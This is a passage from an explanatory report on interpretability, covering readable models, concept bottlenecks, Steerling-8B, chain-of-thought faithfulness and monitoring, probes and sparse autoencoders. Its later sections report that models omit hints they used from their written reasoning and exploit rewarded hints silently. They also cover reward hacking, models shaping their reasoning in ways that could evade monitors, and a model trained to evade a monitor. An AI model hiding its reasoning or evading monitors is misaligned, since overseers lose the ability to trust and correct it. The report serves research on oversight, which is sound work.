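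Fok and Weld list 29 tasks from earlier studies. In five of them, including solving mazes and answering trivia questions, people with AI explanations did better than either people or the AI alone. Fok and Weld judge that the explanations in all five let people check the AI's answer. In three other tasks, people working with the AI did better than either alone, with or without explanations. Two of these, judging the sentiment of a text and logical reasoning, come from a 2021 study by Bansal and colleagues. According to Fok and Weld, that study found highlighted words no more helpful than a display of the AI's confidence. In the remaining 21 tasks, people working with the AI did not do better than both people alone and the AI alone.

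The pattern is striking, but Fok and Weld decided which explanations allowed checking after the results were known. They also accept that explanations can allow checking to different degrees. For example, a valid path proves that a maze has a way out, but an invalid path does not prove that it has none.

If they are right, transparency helps little in the cases its supporters care about most. A judge who reads the CORELS list still cannot check whether police will arrest the defendant again. Noticing that the list omits the current charge may give the judge a reason for doubt, but a much less decisive one than seeing a path cross a wall.

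Fok and Weld add that using a transparent model rather than post-hoc explanations has had no significant effect on decisions. They cite two studies, but one of them, the apartment study, included no post-hoc explanations.

### Users and auditors

Defenders of transparency can reply that the apartment experiments used laypeople with little at stake. Participants in the first experiment received a flat $2.50, regardless of how well they did. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues accept that results might differ with experts or other kinds of model.

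This is a fair limitation, but lack of knowledge does not explain the results. People without a model priced the two-bathroom apartment better than people who were shown one, so ordinary participants knew enough to improve on the model's price. A lack of financial incentive is not an obvious explanation either, since Bohlen and colleagues paid up to £5 extra for accuracy and still found no clear benefit. There is little evidence from professionals. Oliveira e Silva and colleagues found that fraud analysts made no reliable gains from Shapley values, but those analysts did not see a transparent model. None of these experiments gave a transparent model to doctors or judges making the kind of decision they make at work.

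Transparency may matter most to auditors, who examine a model before others use it. An auditor can study the whole model, look for cases where it will fail, and change or reject it, while an end user has only a few minutes and one case. The developers who found the asthma rule were acting as auditors. So were the law students in the bail study, most of whom rejected the model when they could read it.

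A doctor and an auditor can also need different information. The Stanford HAI article, based on an interview with the medical informatics professor Nigam Shah, describes a model that predicted deaths in hospital partly from visits by a priest. A doctor who learns this may dismiss an accurate warning and fail to call the family in time. An auditor could conclude from the same fact that the model is suitable for deciding when to call families but not for choosing treatments.

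There is little experimental evidence that transparency helps auditors. The Airbnb task resembles an audit, but the participants were novices looking at bar charts. The apartment study provides a small example of transparency helping the researchers themselves. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues could read that the model added $350,000 for each bathroom, so they knew which apartments would expose the model's flaws. They say those apartments would have been harder to identify with a black box.

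The researchers then used this knowledge to write the fourth experiment's warning, which led people to correct the model's price more. With the warning, people who saw only the model's price did about as well as people who also saw its coefficients. The warning was enough for the people using the model, though the researchers had to read the model to know where it would fail.

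## Does a readable model have to be less capable?

Rudin calls it a myth that there is "necessarily" a trade-off between how accurate a model is and how easily people can read it. Many developers use black boxes because they expect them to be more accurate than any readable model. Rudin's claim is mainly about tables whose columns have a natural meaning, such as age or number of prior offences. When the columns are well prepared, she writes, neural networks and random forests often predict no better than logistic regression or a short list of rules.

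The CORELS list, which matched COMPAS in Broward County, is one example. Another comes from a competition that FICO, an American credit-scoring company, held in 2018. The organisers asked entrants to build a black box that predicts loan default and then explain it. Rudin's team entered an additive model instead and won a prize. She reports that readable models and explained black boxes performed equally well on the competition's data.

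Rudin also thinks that the usual comparison, in which several algorithms run on one fixed dataset, misses an advantage of readable models. She worked on predicting failures in New York City's electrical grid from records that included free-text repair tickets and accounts of cables from the 1890s. On a fixed version of the data, the algorithms differed by at most 1%. Reading the models revealed problems in the data and false assumptions about how the data arose, and correcting these improved the predictions significantly. This is a good reason to use readable models during development, but a weaker reason to deploy one, because a team could clean its data with a readable model and then train a black box on the result.

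The pneumonia research shows that the performance gap between readable models and black boxes can close as readable methods improve. Neural networks clearly beat logistic regression in the 1990s, but by 2015 an additive model could slightly outperform random forests. A developer who compares a black box only with logistic regression may blame readability for the weakness of an older method.

### Why an accurate simple model may exist

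In the 1950 film *Rashomon*, four characters give different accounts of the same crime. The statistician Leo Breiman borrowed the name for the way many different models can fit the same data about equally well. Semenova, Rudin and Parr (2019), in *A Study in Rashomon Curves and Volumes*, define the Rashomon set as all the models in a class $\mathcal{F}$ whose training error is within θ of the lowest:

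$$\hat R(\mathcal{F},\theta)=\{f\in\mathcal{F}:\hat L(f)\le\hat L(\hat f)+\theta\}$$

Here $\hat L(f)$ is the average error of model *f* on the training data, and $\hat f$ is the model with the lowest error. The Rashomon ratio is the fraction of models in the class that belong to the Rashomon set. If 1,000 out of 100,000 possible models have an error within one percentage point of the lowest, the ratio for θ = 0.01 is 1%.

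The argument for simple models is that a finite dataset often cannot separate many good models, and a large enough collection of good models will probably include a simple one. Semenova and colleagues begin with a case where they can calculate the probability. Suppose that the simple models are a random sample of the whole class. If 1% of the class is good, the chance that a sample of 526 contains no good model is about $0.99^{526}$, or 0.5%. In general, a sample of *m* models contains a good one with a probability of at least 1 − ε if the Rashomon ratio is at least

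$$1-\varepsilon^{1/m}$$

For *m* = 1,000 and ε = 0.005, the ratio has to be at least 0.53%. (The paper's own table of examples for this formula gives ratios about 100,000 times too small.)

Once the simple class contains a good model, developers can search that class alone. Let $L^*$ be the true error of the best complex model, and suppose that some simple model has a true error within γ of it. With a probability of at least 1 − ε, the simple model that fits *n* training cases best has a training error of at most

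$$L^*+\gamma+b\sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/\varepsilon)}{2n}}$$

where *b* is the largest possible error on a single case. With 5,000 cases, *b* = 1 and ε = 0.05, the last term is 1.7 percentage points. If the simple class is small, the model's error on new cases will also probably be close to its training error.

Semenova and colleagues acknowledge that real simple models are not a random sample, and they also give two more realistic conditions under which a large Rashomon set must contain a simple model. Small changes to a model must cause only small changes in its error, and every complex model must have a simple model close to it. The second condition is plausible for a table with ten meaningful columns but implausible for photographs, because no short list of rules about individual pixels behaves like a network that recognises dogs.

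In the random-sample theorems, "simple" means only that the class contains fewer models, so a class of 500 unreadable networks would count as simple. Even if a good readable model exists, finding it may take impractically long, because the search for the best rule list or points system is hard in the worst case.

The relevant Rashomon set depends on errors across the whole population, so nobody can measure it directly. Rudin and colleagues recommend an indirect check, in which a developer runs several different algorithms, such as random forests, neural networks and logistic regression, and compares their accuracy. If they all do about equally well, the Rashomon set is probably large and a search for a readable model is more likely to succeed. The check takes little effort, but if logistic regression matches the others, the developer may already have a readable model and not need the inference.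 If only the black boxes are similarly accurate, the inference would be useful, but it depends on the conditions above.

Semenova and colleagues also studied 52 public datasets, using decision trees of increasing depth or polynomials of increasing degree. In all 52, extra complexity at first lowered the best model's training error. After a certain point, the error stayed about the same while the Rashomon ratio fell, because bad models made up a growing share of the larger class. The turning point was often a good place to stop adding complexity.

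### A small gap in accuracy

Selbæk and Hammer's *Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce* (September 2026) suggests that the trade-off on tabular data is small but real. They trained four kinds of black box (random forests, gradient boosting, neural networks and support vector machines) on 13 public datasets. For the eight datasets with yes-or-no outcomes, such as whether an email is spam, they report AUC, the chance that a model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one.

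| Predictor | Average AUC |
|---|---|
| Black boxes (average of the four kinds) | 0.917 |
| Additive model with one curve per input | 0.900 |
| Predictor rebuilt from SHAP values | 0.895 |
| Linear model | 0.883 |
| Predictor rebuilt from LIME explanations | 0.845 |

Selbæk and Hammer rebuilt a predictor from SHAP values. For each input, they sorted the training cases into about 20 groups by the input's value, then averaged its SHAP values within each group to get a curve. They added the curves together, fitting only a constant. For the tree-based models, they tried two ways of filling in unknown inputs. This choice can change individual SHAP values, but it made almost no difference to the result.

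The rebuilt predictor is itself an additive model, so people could read its curves as they read those of the pneumonia model. It does slightly worse than the additive model that Selbæk and Hammer trained directly on the outcomes. Both do worse than the black boxes, probably because separate curves cannot represent interactions between inputs. Selbæk and Hammer prove a related result for partial dependence curves, which show a model's average output at each value of one input. If the inputs are independent, the sum of these curves is the best possible additive approximation to the model and misses only the interactions. The curves therefore seem to leave out the part of a black box that makes it more accurate, which is a problem for anyone who wants to keep the black box for its accuracy and explain it with one curve per input.

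Out of 1,000 pairs of one positive and one negative case, the black boxes put 83 in the wrong order and the additive model 100. That difference may not matter for filtering spam, but it could matter in screening for a disease. The comparison may also be unfair to both kinds of model. Averaging four black boxes understates what a developer could get by choosing the best one for each dataset. The additive model, unlike the pneumonia model, had no terms for pairs of inputs, and Selbæk and Hammer did not test whether adding a few would close the gap. The spam data also have 57 inputs, so a person could study each curve but could hardly follow a whole prediction.

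### A rule against unnecessary black boxes

Rudin suggests a legal rule against deploying a black box for certain high-stakes decisions when an interpretable model performs equally well. Selling a black box in that case could count as false advertising. She expects the rule to stop companies from selling models that predict re-arrest, and possibly credit scores, but warns that it could discourage useful work if lawmakers applied it too broadly. Companies have little reason to develop models like the CORELS list, because anyone can copy its three rules. Rudin therefore suggests paying developers a lump sum and releasing the model to the public.

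The rule would exclude COMPAS, based on the accuracy figures from Broward County. In the September 2026 comparison, its effect would depend on how close two models' AUCs must be to count as the "same". A regulator who ignored differences of up to 0.02 would forbid the average black box, but one who ignored only differences of up to 0.01 would allow it. The rule also gives sellers a reason not to look hard for a readable alternative. Failing to find one does not prove that none exists, although an algorithm like CORELS can certify that it has found the best rule list for its training data.

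Rudin also offers a weaker version, which would require anyone who introduces a black box to report how accurate interpretable methods are on the same task. Organisations would then have to try such methods, and others could criticise careless attempts. This version seems much easier to enforce, because a regulator could check the reported comparison without settling whether a better readable model exists. Buyers could then decide whether the extra accuracy justified the loss of transparency.

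### Named concepts inside a network

Images and text have no columns with a natural meaning, so a readable model has to construct meaningful inputs. Rudin describes a network that identifies birds by comparing parts of a photograph with parts of training photographs, such as the head of a clay-coloured sparrow. It adds up the similarities to choose a species, and it was about as accurate as the ordinary networks her colleagues built it from. The reader can see which parts the network scores as similar but not why, because an opaque network still computes the similarity.

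A concept bottleneck uses words in a similar role. It routes a model's prediction through named concepts that people can recognise. Madsen and colleagues describe the standard design, which dates from 2020:

$$x\xrightarrow{\;\phi\;}c\xrightarrow{\;\psi\;}y$$

1. People label each training case *x* with concepts, such as "red breast" or "long beak", as well as with the correct answer *y*.
2. An opaque network φ learns to estimate how strongly each concept is present. These estimates are *c*.
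3. A simple function ψ, usually a weighted sum, learns to predict the answer from the estimates alone.

Suppose a model estimates "red breast" at 0.9 and "long beak" at 0.2, and the weights of these concepts for "robin" are 3 and −2. The score for "robin" is 2.7 − 0.4 = 2.3. A birdwatcher who sees that the breast is brown can change the first estimate to 0, and the score falls to −0.4. This could support selective trust, because a person who cannot check the model's answer may still be able to check its concept estimates.

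A fixed list of concepts rarely contains all the information a good prediction needs. During training, the missing information can get into the concept estimates anyway, a problem called concept leakage. Madsen and colleagues give the example of a "sports" concept that also carries hidden information about gender. A network might, for instance, estimate "sports" at 0.9 for articles about men's football and 0.7 for articles about women's football, and the next step could use the difference to predict gendered words. A reader checking whether the model uses gender would find only the "sports" concept.

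Experiments on the concept might not expose the problem. If someone changes the value of "sports", the model's output changes exactly as expected from the weights, so the explanation is faithful to the computation and only the concept's name is wrong. One remedy is to train the final step on people's labels instead of the network's estimates, so that it cannot learn from the hidden information.

### How Steerling-8B works

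In August 2026, Madsen and colleagues described Steerling-8B, a language model with 8 billion parameters and a concept layer near its output. They work for Guide Labs, which offers the model through a product called Clarity, so they have a commercial interest in showing that interpretability reduces capability only slightly.

Like other language models, Steerling converts text into a list of numbers, the hidden state *h*, and uses it to score each possible token (a word or part of a word). These scores are called logits. Steerling divides the hidden state into three parts:

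$$h=\hat k+\hat u+\varepsilon$$

The first part, $\hat k$, combines concepts that have names. The second, $\hat u$, combines concepts that the model learned without names. The residual, ε, is whatever remains. The final step is linear, so the logit of a token *y* divides in the same way, with $W_y$ as the token's weights:

$$\text{logit}(y)=W_y\cdot\hat k+W_y\cdot\hat u+W_y\cdot\varepsilon$$

Suppose the logit of "goal" is 4.6. The concept "football" contributes 2.0 of this, "broadcasting" 0.5, unnamed concepts 1.5 and the residual 0.6. Removing the contribution of "football" lowers the logit by exactly 2.0. If the other tokens' logits stay the same, the odds of "goal" fall by a factor of $e^2$, or about 7.4.

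The equation is exact only because Madsen and colleagues define the residual as *h* minus the other two parts. It would therefore hold for any network and any list of concepts. Unless someone edits a concept, the output is the same as if the final step used *h* directly. Steerling's distinguishing feature is its training, which penalises concept estimates that disagree with the labels and randomly removes the residual so that predictions depend less on it.

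Madsen and colleagues set five conditions for calling a model inherently interpretable.

| Condition | Requirement |
|---|---|
| Nativeness | The concepts or inputs in the explanation are part of the computation that produces the output |
| Agreement | The explanation correctly predicts the effect of changing them |
| Validity | Training prepared the model for changes of this kind |
| Interpretation | Each concept's description is accurate |
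| Coverage | The explanation accounts for at least a stated share of the output and reports what is left |

The first three conditions concern the model's numbers, and the last two concern how people interpret them. A "sports" concept that also encodes gender can meet the first three and still fail on interpretation.

Guide Labs needed a much larger list of concepts than any that existed. A language model tagged 44 million passages with short phrases, producing about 14 million different tags. Software sorted the tags into 80,000 clusters and discarded the incoherent ones. A language model named the rest, and the team merged near-duplicates. The final library has more than 33,000 concepts, and another model used them to label 1.5 trillion tokens of text.

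Annotators checked a small sample of concepts. For 100 concepts, they saw only the words most strongly associated with each one. They recognised a concept in 55% of their judgments and called the words incoherent or noisy in 17%. For 34 concepts, annotators also rated possible names without knowing the source of each name. The library's names averaged 3.98 out of 5, compared with 3.50 for names written by other people and 2.72 for names of similar but different concepts.

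These results suggest that most names fit the labelled text, but they do not show whether a number inside the trained network carries only what its name describes. To check this, Madsen and colleagues asked a language model to rate how well each concept's name matches the tokens that the concept makes most likely. The final version averaged 3.81 out of 5. A "sports" concept that also carries other information could still get a high rating if it mainly promoted words about sport.

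To guard against leakage, the team also fed the correct labels to the final step at least half the time during the main phase of training. They later phased this out because a finished model has to rely on its own estimates on new text. A separate penalty discourages named and unnamed concepts from carrying the same information. But when Guide Labs trained the model to follow instructions, the measured overlap rose from 1.55 to 2.86.

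Coverage is also hard to judge. By Guide Labs' measure, concepts account for 89% of the final model's logits and the residual for the other 11%. But the 89% includes both named and unnamed concepts, so it doesn't show how much of a prediction people can read in familiar terms. Steerling has three unnamed concepts for every named one, and a token's logit can draw on up to 32 named and 128 unnamed concepts, far more than anyone can keep in mind.

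Madsen and colleagues say they offer "a targeted guarantee for specified attribution queries" and do not claim that people can understand the whole network. Users can ask which input words mattered, which concepts contributed to the output, and which training texts resemble it, though those texts may not have caused it. None of the answers explains how the rest of the network, about 96% of its parameters, determines which concepts are present.

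This limits how well Steerling can support selective trust. A doctor who asks why it recommends a drug might learn that a concept for heart disease contributed, but would not learn how the model concluded that the drug suits this patient. The library's concepts mostly describe topics, not steps of reasoning.

### What the concept layer costs

Guide Labs measured how much the concept layer reduces capability by training small models with and without it, across a roughly thousandfold range of computation. Madsen and colleagues conclude that the reduction is small and does not grow with scale. They also report that all four of their interpretability measures improved with more computation.

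The curves behind the first conclusion are difficult to interpret. Loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text, fell slightly faster with more computation when models had the concept layer. If that trend continued, models with the layer would eventually overtake those without it. Madsen and colleagues instead suggest that the layer handicapped their smallest models. It takes up about 89% of the parameters in a model with 10 million parameters, compared with 4% in Steerling. That explanation is plausible, but the same handicap makes it hard to estimate from small models how much the layer worsens predictions in large ones. The researchers' best fit predicted a loss of 2.61 for Steerling, and the actual loss was 2.72. The difference corresponds to giving the correct token roughly 10% less probability.

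A smaller experiment gives more direct evidence that a fully readable model would lose some capability. Removing the residual forces the entire prediction through the concepts. When Guide Labs tried this with a 1-billion-parameter model, it lost enough capability that the team kept the residual. The small loss of capability that Madsen and colleagues report therefore applies to a design in which some information can bypass the concepts.

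They also compare Steerling with other open models of similar size, which they say used 2 to 16 times as much computation. Before instruction training, Steerling averaged 51.6% on seven benchmarks, about 10% lower in relative terms than the 57.8% average for six other models. The gap is much larger for the versions trained to follow instructions. The table shows averages for the four benchmarks used in both of the paper's comparisons. These benchmarks cover general knowledge, science and two levels of mathematics. The averages were calculated for this report from the published scores.

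| Model | Before instruction training | After instruction training |
|---|---|---|
| Steerling-8B | 37.8% | 38.7% |
| LLaMA 2 7B | 27.4% | 33.6% |
| DeepSeek 7B | 29.9% | 44.1% |
| LLaMA 3 8B | 45.8% | 64.7% |
| LLaDA 8B | 53.4% | 64.8% |
| OLMo 2 7B | 57.5% | 60.2% |

The other five models gained almost 11 points on average, while Steerling gained one and so fell from 5 points behind their average to 15. These figures cannot show whether the concept layer is responsible, because the models also differ in computation, training data and method. A fair test would need a second 8-billion-parameter model with the same training but no concept layer. Still, most people use models that follow instructions, so the 10% figure gives too favourable an impression of what they would get.

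### Readable circuits and the frontier

Researchers at OpenAI have tried to make the whole computation readable, not only the last step. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao and colleagues (2025) trained small language models on computer code while forcing most of their weights to be zero. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in a thousand was nonzero, so each neuron had few connections and the researchers could trace complete mechanisms.

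One mechanism determines whether a piece of quoted text in a program closes with a single or a double quotation mark. One neuron detects quotation marks, and another distinguishes the two kinds. A later step finds the opening mark and copies its type to the end of the text. On a set of simple tasks like this, the parts of the network that performed the task were about 16 times smaller than in ordinary models with similar loss. Such a mechanism shows how the model reaches its answer, which Steerling's list of concepts does not.

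But Gao and colleagues estimate that sparse models take 100 to 1,000 times as much computation to train and use as ordinary models of equal capability. Larger models gave a better combination of capability and readability, but the researchers struggled to keep models readable beyond tens of millions of non-zero weights.

The leading companies do not publish the size of the models they sell in late 2026, but older models provide a lower bound. Moonshot AI's Kimi K2, released in July 2025, has a trillion parameters, about 125 times as many as Steerling, although it uses only about 32 billion of them for each token. By 2025, many models had taken more than 10^25 calculations to train, the level above which the European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk. Steerling's training took 7.6 × 10^22, less than a hundredth of that level.

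For now, Rudin's rule would therefore do little to restrict the most capable language models, because no readable model performs as well. Guide Labs' results give some reason to expect a concept layer to remain practical in a much larger model. For that to be true of frontier models, the trends the company measured would have to continue over at least another hundredfold increase in computation.

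## Can a trained language model be reliably explained afterwards?

The most capable language models are black boxes, so anyone who wants to know why one gave an answer needs a post-hoc explanation. The model can write an account of its own reasoning, or researchers can examine the numbers inside the network as it runs.

Many current models write such an account by default, called a chain of thought, in which they work through a problem before answering. Unlike a LIME or SHAP explanation, this text is part of the computation, because the model reads it as it goes and each step can influence the next. But the network also does many calculations for every token, and these can settle the answer without leaving a trace in the text. Madsen and colleagues class chains of thought with other post-hoc methods because a model may write a plausible reason that had nothing to do with its answer.

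### Planting a hint

The usual test of a chain of thought's faithfulness has four steps:

1. Researchers ask a model a multiple-choice question.
2. They ask it again with a hint that points to a different answer, such as a remark that a professor thinks the answer is B.
3. If the model switches to B, the hint probably caused the switch.
4. They check whether the chain of thought mentions the hint.

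If a model switches to the hinted answer on 40 questions and mentions the hint on 10 of them, its score is 25%.

Turpin, Michael and colleagues (2023) ran an early version of this test in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think*. They nudged GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 towards particular answers, either by making A the correct answer in every worked example in the prompt or by suggesting an answer. Accuracy on a set of 13 reasoning tasks fell by as much as 36%, with the largest drop when the prompt suggested an answer. The researchers read 426 explanations that supported a biased answer, and only one mentioned the influence.

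*Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Chen, Benton and colleagues, 2025) tested two models that, unlike those earlier ones, had been trained to reason at length. It used six kinds of hint and corrected for changes of answer that would have happened by chance. When Claude 3.7 Sonnet used a hint, it mentioned it 25% of the time, and DeepSeek R1 did so 39% of the time. Claude's chains of thought averaged about 2,000 tokens when unfaithful and about 1,400 when faithful, so lack of space did not cause the omissions.

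Chen and colleagues also tried rewarding a model for correct answers on hard problems, hoping it would rely more on its written reasoning. Its faithfulness score rose at first but levelled off at 28% on one set of questions and 20% on another. In another experiment, they trained models in six environments where a hint revealed the rewarded answer. The models learned to exploit the hint on more than 99% of prompts, but in five of the six environments they mentioned it less than 2% of the time.

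Both of those models are old by the standards of late 2026, and the test is narrow. Researchers can recognise the omission only because they planted the hint themselves. A simple hint is also the kind of influence a model least needs to write about, because following it takes no working out. Dhoot repeated a test of this point on eleven models, which readily followed simple hints, even wrong ones, but wrote out the calculation when a hint required one. For example, if the hint is that the right option is number (37 × 14 mod 4) + 1, a model that cannot work this out without writing has to put the steps in its chain of thought, where a reader can see them.

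A chain of thought is therefore more trustworthy when the model could not have reached its answer without it. A plausible style is a weaker reason for trust, because models trained on human approval can learn to make wrong answers sound plausible too. But whether a model needs to write out its reasoning to reach an answer can change as models improve.

### Will written reasoning stay informative?

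Developers already use chains of thought to look for misbehaviour. *Monitoring Monitorability*, an OpenAI study, found that monitors given a model's chain of thought catch more misbehaviour than monitors given only its actions. It also found that frontier models are generally but not perfectly monitorable, and that longer chains are typically easier to monitor. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025), a joint paper by researchers from several rival companies and institutes, calls this kind of oversight a "new and fragile opportunity".

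In *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*, Wang, Low and colleagues at OpenAI (2026) measured two things that make a chain of thought less useful to a monitor. The first is how well a model solves problems without writing out its reasoning. The second is controllability, meaning how far a model can shape its written reasoning on request, for instance by leaving out a topic. A model that can do this when asked might also be able to do it to evade a monitor.

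Wang and colleagues found that models are better at reasoning without writing when their base model has a lower perplexity, meaning it predicts text better. (A model that always gave the correct next token a probability of one in four would have a perplexity of 4.) Some changes to a network's architecture also improve this ability. Reinforcement learning and training on text written by other models can increase controllability. They call both measures imperfect proxies, but conclude that models will become harder to monitor through their chains of thought as developers scale them up.

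In March 2026, OpenAI reported that frontier models were surprisingly bad at controlling their chains of thought, and that controllability fell quickly with more training after the initial stage. Eight months later, Wang and colleagues had a less reassuring finding, that such training can raise controllability. The two results may come from different kinds of training, but developers can no longer assume that more training will reduce controllability.

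*Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability* (draganover, 2026) collects evidence from several sources that improving a base model's perplexity consistently makes the finished model better at unwritten reasoning. If so, a developer cannot simply leave out the step that makes chains of thought less informative, because predicting text well is the purpose of the first stage of training. The *Technical primer* (2026) from the AI Security Institute, a British government body, warns that some of the most useful monitoring techniques could degrade. The institute reported the same month that frontier models are becoming harder to oversee.

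Developers might be able to counteract the trend. Bakker and Anwar (2026), in *Monitorability Is Trainable*, describe an extra stage of training that rewards a model when its chain of thought is informative about its output. They define "informative" by mutual information, which measures how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. For a given prompt, the mutual information between a chain *C* and an output *Y* is

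$$I(C;Y)=\mathbb{E}\left[\log_2\frac{p(Y\mid C)}{p(Y)}\right]$$

If reading the chain of thought raises an output's estimated probability from 25% to 100%, the chain has supplied two bits of information about that output. The researchers tried this on three models whose earlier training had made their chains of thought less useful, in one case by teaching the model to evade a monitor. Monitorability improved in all three.

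This is encouraging, and the method needs no monitor during training, so the model does not learn to satisfy a particular monitor. But the reward measures something closer to fidelity than to faithfulness. A chain of thought that only announced the answer would be very informative about the output without showing how the model reached it. Bakker and Anwar did find that the method helped monitors predict unsafe responses, which may be enough for monitoring.

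### Information present and information used

Researchers who distrust the written account can look inside the network. A developer can print every weight and every activation (a number that the network computes while processing a text), but these numbers have no labels. Mechanistic interpretability is the attempt to work out what they do, and it could in principle turn a black box into a transparent model. Whether it has done so depends on whether researchers are describing the network's own parts or a second model that they fitted to those parts.

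A probe is the simplest tool. Researchers collect activations from many texts, label each text for some property, and train a small classifier to predict the label from the activations. For a list of activations *h*, a linear probe computes

$$\hat p=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(w\cdot h+b)}}$$

where $\hat p$ is the estimated probability that the property is present, and *w* and *b* are numbers learned from the examples. If the probe does well on new texts, the activations contain information about the property.

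A model's activations may contain information that the model doesn't use. For example, a loan model might have two activations, one recording whether the applicant has a job and the other recording the applicant's sex, with the next layer reading only the first. A probe, which is a linear classifier trained on the activations, would identify the applicant's sex perfectly, but changing the second activation would never change a decision. An investigator who treated the probe's result as an explanation would wrongly conclude that the model bases its decisions on sex. A failed probe doesn't prove that the information is absent either, because a linear classifier can miss information that the network stores in a more complicated form.

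For some purposes, it is enough that the information is present. *Models know when they’re reward hacking* (2026), from the interpretability company Goodfire, reports an internal signal that accompanies reward hacking, in which a model gets a high score in a way its developers did not intend, such as cheating on a test. Probes can detect this signal while a model runs. They can serve as an alarm for cheating without identifying its cause. But the link between the signal and the behaviour comes from the examples used to train the probe, and it may not hold for a new model or an unfamiliar way of cheating, much as the letters on chest X-rays stopped predicting COVID-19 at new hospitals.

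### Sparse autoencoders

With probes, researchers can find only what they think to look for. They would prefer a complete list of the concepts in a network, but for years the main obstacle seemed to be that individual neurons have no single meaning. *Locate, Steer, and Improve* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives the standard explanation, which is that networks represent more concepts than they have neurons by giving each concept a direction, or pattern across many neurons. This is called superposition, and it makes a single neuron respond to several unrelated concepts.

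A network with two neurons could represent three concepts in this way, by placing them 120 degrees apart:

| Concept | First neuron | Second neuron |
|---|---|---|
| Cats | 1 | 0 |
| Tax | −0.5 | 0.87 |
| Rain | −0.5 | −0.87 |

The first neuron reacts to all three concepts, so its value alone is hard to interpret. But if each text mentions only one concept, the two neurons' values together identify that concept.

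A sparse autoencoder is a separate network that tries to recover such directions. It rewrites each list of activations *x* as a sum of learned directions $f_j$, called features, each with a strength $a_j$ that is never negative. In the classic version, training minimises

$$\Bigl\|x-\sum_j a_j f_j\Bigr\|^2+\lambda\sum_j a_j$$

The first term rewards an accurate reconstruction. The second, weighted by λ, pushes most strengths to zero, so only a few features explain each text. Researchers then name each feature after reading the texts that activate it most strongly.

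The example also shows why the result may not be unique. A text about both tax and rain produces the values (−1, 0). One autoencoder might represent this as "tax" plus "rain", while another might have a single feature that points in exactly that direction and reconstruct the text's activations just as well. With thousands of neurons and a limited number of features, training settles many such choices, partly by chance. In 2026, Korznikov and colleagues raised the problem that autoencoders trained on the same network from different random seeds, or starting values, learn different features. Their *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* also tested the method on artificial data whose true features were known. The autoencoders accounted for 71% of the variation in the data but recovered only 9% of the features.

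If the list of concepts a sparse autoencoder finds changes with the random seed, part of the list comes from the autoencoder and not from the network. Sokol and Vogt ask whether an explanation's information comes from the model's own structure or from a second model. By that criterion, sparse autoencoders are mostly post-hoc. A feature can still be useful, as a LIME weight can, but it needs a separate test.

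### Changing a part and checking the output

Researchers can test whether a feature causes a behaviour by changing the feature and running the network again. They can weaken it, strengthen it or replace it with its value from another text, then see whether the behaviour changes as they predicted. In the imaginary loan model, changing the activation for sex would have no effect, which would show that the accusation was false.

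Goel, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) give a clear example from Anthropic in *Circuits Updates*. They asked Claude 3.5 Haiku 129 two-option multiple-choice questions, and it answered all of them correctly. When they added a statement that the user meant to do harm with the answer, accuracy fell to 48.1% (62 questions). They traced the fall to interactions between features that detect harm and features linked to refusal, which reduced the network's attention to the correct option. When they suppressed a single refusal feature, accuracy rose to 93% (120 questions).

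This is much better evidence than a probe could provide. The researchers named a mechanism, predicted what would happen without it, and recovered 58 of the 67 lost answers. They describe the work as preliminary, and it concerns one behaviour of one fairly small model. The feature does not explain why the other nine answers stayed wrong. The result also does not settle whether the model was withholding answers on purpose. An accuracy of 48.1% with two options is about what guessing would produce, which fits a model that has lost track of the right answer at least as well as one that deliberately picks the wrong one.

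Interventions can mislead as well. A large enough push in almost any direction will change what a network does, and it may put the network in a state that no real text would produce, like the invented defendants that LIME and SHAP rely on. Researchers therefore compare the effect with that of a random push of the same size. A successful intervention also shows only that a part matters in the cases tested, and another part may do the same job in other cases.

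### Can people read the neurons after all?

Some researchers now doubt that they needed a second network to find meaningful parts. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026), Nick Cammarata of Goodfire argues that most individual neurons are understandable. Cammarata estimates that about 90% of the neurons in one open language model have one main function, if positive and negative activations are counted separately. That condition matters for neurons like the first one in the example of cats, tax and rain, where a positive value always means cats but a negative value could mean tax or rain.

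A month later, Anthropic's researchers found a compatible result in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, that a neuron rarely contributes two unrelated concepts at the same time. This claim is slightly weaker than Cammarata's, because a neuron could still contribute one concept in one text and a different one in another.

If these findings hold for other models, they remove a serious objection to reverse-engineering. Neurons are parts of the network that produces the answers, and they do not depend on the seed of a separate autoencoder. Describing them correctly would therefore bring a language model closer to being transparent than any list of autoencoder features could.

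A reliable explanation would still be a long way off even if each neuron had a 90% chance of having one main job. If a mechanism runs through 20 neurons and these chances are independent, the chance that all 20 have one main job is $0.9^{20}$, or about 12%. A neuron with one main job can also have minor ones. Knowing every neuron's job would meet only the easier part of Merry and colleagues' test of explainability, which also requires an explanation of how the parts combine. In a large language model, most of the difficulty lies in explaining those combinations.

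### Translating activations into words

Another approach gives up on listing parts and trains a language model to describe activations in ordinary sentences. *LatentQA* trained a model to answer questions about another model's activations, using a dataset of activations paired with questions and answers. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, describe a tool from Anthropic that needs no questions. It works as follows:

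1. Researchers record the activations *h* at one point in a text.
2. A copy of the model, the verbaliser, receives these numbers and writes a short description.
3. A second, shortened copy, the reconstructor, reads only the description and tries to rebuild the numbers. Its attempt is $\hat h$.
4. Training rewards both copies for making $\hat h$ closer to *h*.

The researchers report the quality of the reconstruction as

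$$1-\frac{\mathbb{E}\,\|h-\hat h\|^2}{\mathbb{E}\,\|h-\bar h\|^2}$$

where $\bar h$ is the average activation. A description that conveyed nothing would score 0 and a perfect one would score 1. Their finished tools scored between 0.6 and 0.8.

Anthropic says it chose this target because nobody knows what an activation represents, so nobody can check a description directly. But a description can produce an accurate reconstruction and still be false. The two copies could in theory develop a private code. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested for one by paraphrasing the descriptions and translating them into French. Reconstruction got only slightly worse, so the ordinary meaning of the words carries most of the information.

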